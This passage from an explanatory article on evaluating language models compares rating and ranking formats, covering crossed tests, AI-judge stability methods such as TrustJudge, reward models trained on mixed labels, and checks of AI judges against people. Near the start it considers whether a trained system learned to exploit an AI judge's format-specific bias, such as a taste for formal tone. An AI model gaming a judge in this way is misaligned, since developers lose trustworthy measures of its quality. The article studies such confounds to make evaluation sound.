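| Rating-trained, ranking test | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Ranking-trained, ranking test | 11.2 | 10.4 |
| Rating-trained, rating test | 5.0 | 5.8 |
| Ranking-trained, rating test | 4.3 | 0.1 |

The average gain is about 6 points in both columns, so there is no sign that GPT-3.5-Turbo generally rated systems more favourably when they were trained on its labels. The comparison is imperfect because the two columns use different reward models. But people also preferred the systems' answers to the base model's, so it is unlikely that the systems had learned only to produce answers that GPT-3.5-Turbo rates highly.

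A general bias towards certain answers would also barely change the crossed effect. If GPT-3.5-Turbo's bias added 3 points to both systems' scores in both tests, neither system's lead would change. But a bias that appears in only one format could change the leads. Suppose GPT-3.5-Turbo favours a formal tone when it rates answers but not when it ranks them, and people don't favour it in either format. The rating-trained system would learn to choose formal answers, which would give it an advantage in GPT-3.5-Turbo's rating test that it wouldn't have in people's.

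The results fit this explanation. In the rating test, the rating-trained system's lead was 5 points larger when GPT-3.5-Turbo was the judge than when people were. But this difference could be due to chance, since its margin of error is up to about 8 points, and the different reward models could also have contributed.

The shared judge therefore mainly casts doubt on the claim that rating tests favour systems trained on ratings. It can't explain why people who ranked the answers preferred the system trained on rankings, since no human judgements went into the training.

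## How to keep the format from deciding the winner

A developer who tests two models in only one format can't tell whether the winner is better or was just trained on the same kind of judgement. The most direct remedy is a crossed test like the one Bansal and colleagues ran. Developers can also make AI judges more stable, combine ratings with rankings, and check the judges against people.

### The crossed test

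A crossed test starts with ratings and rankings of the same answers by the same raters. The developer trains one system on the ratings and another on the rankings, and keeps everything else as similar as possible, including the starting model and the number of labels. Both systems then answer the same new prompts, and raters compare their answers with those of a reference model, using both rating and ranking. These raters should be different from the ones who supplied the training labels, because otherwise a system could win by having learned one judge's tastes.

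The invented win rates below show three possible outcomes.

| What is true | Ranking test: rating-trained | Ranking test: ranking-trained | Rating test: rating-trained | Rating test: ranking-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ranking-trained system is better | 42% | 48% | 44% | 50% |
| Only a matching format helps | 42% | 48% | 50% | 44% |
| Both | 42% | 48% | 46% | 46% |

A developer who ran only the ranking test would see the same 6-point lead every time. The rating test separates the three cases. Let $D_{\text{rank}}$ be the ranking-trained system's lead in the ranking test and $D_{\text{rate}}$ its lead in the rating test, which is negative if it trails:

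$$\text{average lead} = \frac{D_{\text{rank}} + D_{\text{rate}}}{2} \qquad \text{crossed effect} = D_{\text{rank}} - D_{\text{rate}}$$

If one system is better and matching doesn't help, the average lead is 6 points and the crossed effect is 0. If only matching helps, the average lead is 0 and the crossed effect is 12. In the mixed case, the average lead is 3 and the crossed effect is 6, so the ranking-trained system is 3 points better on average, and the test format raises or lowers that lead by 3 points.

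The human results in Bansal and colleagues' experiment look like the mixed case, with the ranking-trained system ahead by 2.6 points on average and a crossed effect of 6.6 points. But the margin of error on that lead is up to about 4 points, so these results can't show that the ranking-trained system was better overall.

Random ties shrink a lead, so they can look like a crossed effect when one format produces more of them. For example, if half of the rating comparisons end in ties and those ties are random, a 3-point lead in that test corresponds to a 6-point lead without them (3 divided by 0.5). The developer should therefore report wins, ties and losses for all four results.

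Each result and the crossed effect also need a margin of error. One way to estimate it for the crossed effect is to draw a new set of prompts at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and recalculate the effect. After a few thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the recalculated values gives the interval. The four verdicts on each prompt are kept together, so a hard prompt counts against both systems. The interval doesn't include chance variation in training, which takes several training runs to measure. Bansal and colleagues' table for the RoBERTa reward models has all four win rates, but no error bars or tie rates.

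A developer who finds a large crossed effect still has to decide which test matters more. Most chatbot users see one answer at a time, which is closer to a rating test. But a user who never sees the tip about separate pots for basil won't know the answer left it out, and their basil may die without it.

### More stable AI judges

An AI judge should see every pair of answers in both orders. If its choice changes, researchers often record a tie, as Bansal and colleagues did, even if the judge was confident in one order and nearly undecided in the other. TrustJudge, the method that Wang and colleagues developed, adds up the judge's probabilities instead. For each outcome $k$ (A wins, B wins or a tie), the total is:

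$$m(k) = p_{\text{A first}}(k) + p_{\text{B first}}(k)$$

Suppose that when A comes first, the judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, B 20% and a tie 10%. When B comes first, the judge gives A 40%, B 50% and a tie 10%. The judge's choice changes with the order, but A wins because it has the highest total across both orders (1.1, against 0.7 for B and 0.2 for a tie).

With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this raised the share of verdicts that matched the reference from 80.4% to 81.6%. With the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B, the share rose from 72.1% to 78.9%. Even breaking ties at random would have produced some of this gain, because a tie counted as wrong whenever the reference had a winner.

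The method also produced fewer contradictions between verdicts, such as A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. In groups of five answers, the rate fell from 15.2% to 4.4% with Llama-3.1-70B. Wang and colleagues found that most contradictions involved ties. They also count it as a contradiction if A ties with B, B ties with C and A beats C. But that pattern can be sensible, because a judge may miss the small differences between A and B and between B and C, yet detect the larger one between A and C.

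Repeating a question reduces random variation. Yagubyan took small samples from the 50 trials of each question and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50. On average, it took 11 trials to match 95% of the time, and 15 for the least stable questions. The study was small. These numbers are also slightly too low because each sample came from the same 50 trials it was compared with.

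The number of trials needed depends heavily on how consistently the judge answers a given question. If a judge picks the same answer 86% of the time, the majority of three trials matches that answer about 95% of the time. If it picks that answer only 60% of the time, reaching the same reliability takes about 65 trials. A developer can save money by running extra trials only on questions where the first few verdicts differ.

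When comparing two models over a whole benchmark, it is usually better to use judge calls on new prompts than on judging the same prompts again. Repeats reduce only the judge's random variation, while new prompts also reduce the effect of which prompts happen to be in the benchmark.

For single answers, TrustJudge takes the probability-weighted average of the judge's scores on a finer scale, such as 1 to 100. If $P(s)$ is the probability of the score $s$, the result on a scale from 1 to 5 is:

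$$S = 1 + \frac{4}{99}\left(\sum_{s=1}^{100} s\,P(s) - 1\right)$$

The paper's main formula leaves out the shift by 1. This omission would turn a perfect 100 into 4.04, but it doesn't affect the order of the answers.

For example, two answers might both have 80 as their most likely score but averages of 83.5 and 76.5. On the five-point scale, those averages become 4.33 and 4.05, so the first answer wins instead of tying.

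The full method lowers Llama-3.1-70B's conflict rate from 23.32% to 14.89%. Most of that drop comes from averaging on the original five-point scale, which alone lowers the rate to 17.08%. But when the judge assessed factuality, coherence and helpfulness separately, the conflict rate with the full method was still 41.47%.

### Consistent and wrong

Fewer conflicts don't necessarily mean better verdicts. On the five-point scale, Llama-3.1-70B's TrustJudge scores were closer to the reference than its ordinary scores in only 51.8% of cases. For Llama-3.2-3B the figure was 45.4%, so its scores got slightly worse even though its conflict rate fell.

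There is better evidence that averaging improves accuracy. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested four judges on pairs of answers with known human preferences. The average beat the most likely verdict in 92 of 120 cases. GPT-4o's most likely scores, on a scale from 1 to 9, tied on 17% of the pairs in the RewardBench benchmark, and the averages favoured the right answer on 72% of those ties. Without averaging, extending the scale to 99 raised the share of ties to 20%.

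Asking the judge to explain its reasoning before giving a score often made the averages less accurate. The judge tended to settle on one line of reasoning, so its probabilities reflected less of its original uncertainty. Averaging also requires access to those probabilities, which some commercial providers don't offer. Without them, sampling several scores and averaging them is a rougher substitute.

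TrustJudge also used its scores to choose training data for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. With GPT-4o as the judge, the trained model's win rate was 24.2%, compared with 20.9% for a copy trained with ordinary five-point scores. The paper reports a 16.21% improvement over five-point scores, but that figure is the gain over the model before this training. GPT-4o only compared answers side by side, so the result doesn't show whether the advantage would remain if answers were rated individually.

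### Using both formats

Developers can also collect both scores and comparisons. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, had three to five people judge two answers to each prompt. The raters scored both answers on five-point scales for helpfulness and other qualities, then chose one as slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could reject both answers as invalid.

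The preferences closely followed the differences in helpfulness scores, with a correlation of 0.90. This doesn't show that separate ratings would match rankings equally well, because people could see both answers and had just scored them when they chose. The rankings still added information beyond the scores, since people consistently preferred one answer in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness score.

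The researchers then trained reward models on each kind of label, all starting from Llama-3.1-70B, and tested them on RewardBench. A reward model gets a pair right if it scores the better answer higher.

| Training labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
| Preferences without their strength | 91.5% |
| Preferences weighted by strength | 92.7% |
| Ratings first, then weighted preferences | 93.7% |

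The researchers weighted each preference by multiplying the usual ranking loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". Using both kinds of label gave the best result, but with 2,985 test pairs, differences of less than a point could be due to chance. A version of the combined model with one further adjustment scored 94.1% and ranked first on the public leaderboard in October 2024.

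RewardBench checks which of two answers a model ranks higher, so if matching the evaluation format gave an advantage, models trained on preferences should have benefited, but there was no sign that they did. The researchers didn't run an equivalent test with ratings, so this is only half of a crossed test.

They also cleaned the preferences before training by dropping outlying votes and pairs without a clear winner, which raised a weighted version of kappa from 0.49 to 0.88. The remaining labels were more reliable, but the cleaning also removed many close pairs, where ratings and rankings conflict most.

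Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, keep ties and weak preferences instead of dropping them. They give each label a number $z$, which is 1 if the first answer is better, 0.75 if it is slightly better, 0.5 for a tie, and so on down to 0. If $\Delta$ is the first answer's reward score minus the second's, the loss is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -z \log \sigma(\Delta) - (1 - z)\log \sigma(-\Delta)$$

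For a tie, the loss is lowest when both answers get the same score. For "slightly better", it is lowest when the first answer scores about 1.1 points higher, which gives it a 75% chance of winning. In the researchers' experiments, finer labels produced more accurate reward models, and including some ties also helped. With this loss, Bansal and colleagues could have kept the 47% of rankings they dropped as ties.

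The method assumes that the labels average out to the share of people who would prefer the first answer. Liu and colleagues therefore suggest telling raters that "slightly better" means 75% of people would prefer that answer. They also assume that offering a different set of labels doesn't shift the average, which is doubtful if people form preferences partly in response to how the question is asked.

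Even perfect rankings have no fixed scale. The winner of a comparison between two terrible answers is still terrible. In the painting study, Zhao and colleagues used the experts' comparisons to put the paintings in order and their ratings to set the scale. They estimated a quality $q$ for each painting from the comparisons, then converted it to a score from 1 to 5:

$$\hat{s} = 1 + 4\,\sigma(aq + b)$$

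The constants $a$ and $b$ are set using "anchors", paintings whose ratings the experts largely agreed on, so that the anchors' scores end up close to their average ratings. Two ways of estimating $q$ gave nearly the same final order, with a correlation of 0.995. Without the anchors, the average gap between the two sets of scores grew from 0.16 to 0.28 points. The scores therefore don't depend much on the method, but both methods used the same expert judgements and would share any bias in them.

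*Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI judgements of search results. The AI judge first ranks the documents found for each query by comparing them. It then answers five yes-or-no questions about each document, such as whether it directly answers the query. The questions are the same for every query, so they provide a common scale. The method shifts and stretches each query's scores to fit the answers, without changing the order of its documents.

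As a check, 46 people graded documents without seeing the scores. The adjustment raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. Chatbot prompts vary more than search queries, so five fixed questions may not work as well for them.

### Checking an AI judge against people

Before relying on an AI judge, a developer should have several people judge a sample of the same items, in the same format and with the same rule for ties. The sample should come from the models and prompts in the actual test, because agreement depends on how close the answers are in quality.

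Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a formal check in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. Like the comparison in Bamberger and colleagues' persuasion study, it leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the AI judge agrees with the remaining people as well as that person does. The AI judge gets a small allowance because it costs less than a person. It passes if, with this allowance, it matches or outperforms at least half of the people.

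An AI judge that passes can stand in for one of the raters, but passing is easy if the raters barely agree with each other. The judge can also pass even if its mistakes mostly favour one model. The developer should therefore measure overall agreement between people and the AI judge, and also compare the win rates they give each model.

The human verdicts can also correct the AI judge's result. Suppose the AI judge picks model A on 60% of 2,000 prompts, and people judge a random 200 of them. On those 200, the AI judge picks A 61% of the time and people pick it 55%. Subtracting the 6-point difference from 60% gives a corrected win rate of 54%.

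This correction may add little precision. If people and the AI judge disagree on 20% of the 200 prompts, the corrected win rate has a margin of error of about 6.5 points, compared with 6.9 for the 200 human verdicts alone. An AI judge that agrees with people 80% of the time is therefore a poor substitute for more human verdicts when the two models are close.

### When the answer can be checked

Some questions don't require raters to state a preference. If a program can run a piece of code or compare a calculation with the known result, that check should decide whether the answer is correct. Bansal and colleagues make a similar point about mathematical proofs, where each step is either right or wrong. A program can also find a forbidden word that an AI judge overlooks, as in Tripathi and colleagues' formatting tests.

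A set of tests can miss a bug, and code that passes them all can still be unreadable. A developer can discard the answers that fail such checks and ask raters to compare only the rest, for example on clarity. Raters then can't choose an incorrect answer for its style, unless the checks missed the error.

### Choosing by cost and purpose

Bansal and colleagues paid $150 for 24,600 AI ratings and $600 for 46,500 AI rankings. A ranking cost about twice as much as a rating, 1.3 cents against 0.6, because GPT-3.5-Turbo had to judge each pair in both orders. A prompt with five answers needs either five ratings, which cost about 3 cents, or ten pairwise rankings, which cost about 13 cents. Judging each pair 11 times in random order would raise the cost of the rankings to about 70 cents.

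As the number of answers grows, the number of pairs grows faster than the number of ratings. Sixty-four answers need 64 ratings but form 2,016 pairs. Developers can skip many of these pairs. A knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons, but one bad verdict can eliminate the best answer. Zhao and colleagues had experts compare only half the possible pairs of paintings. In a simulation, rankings from half the pairs correlated at 0.986 with rankings from all of them.

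Ratings are better when a developer needs to know whether an answer is good enough, not just better than another. They also work well for tracking quality over time, scoring many answers cheaply and checking explicit rules. Small AI judges may also do better with ratings. In Wang and colleagues' tests of averaged scores, Llama-3.1-8B reached 79.3% on RewardBench with ratings and at most 74.2% with rankings. GPT-4o did slightly better with rankings, scoring 90.5% against 88.0%.

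Rankings are more useful than ratings for choosing between two good models, especially on qualities such as humour that are hard to score without a comparison. The experts in the painting study agreed more when they compared paintings than when they rated them. But an AI judge that ranks answers needs extra checks, because answer order and an assertive style can easily change its choice.

Using both formats is worth the extra work when the result will decide which model to release, or when one of the models learned from the same format as the main test. The developer can rank all the answers and rate a random sample. If the same model leads clearly both times, the format probably didn't decide the winner.

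A developer who can run only one test can use the format that the favoured model wasn't trained on. If that model still leads, a matching format can't be the reason, though the lead may be smaller than the model's real advantage.
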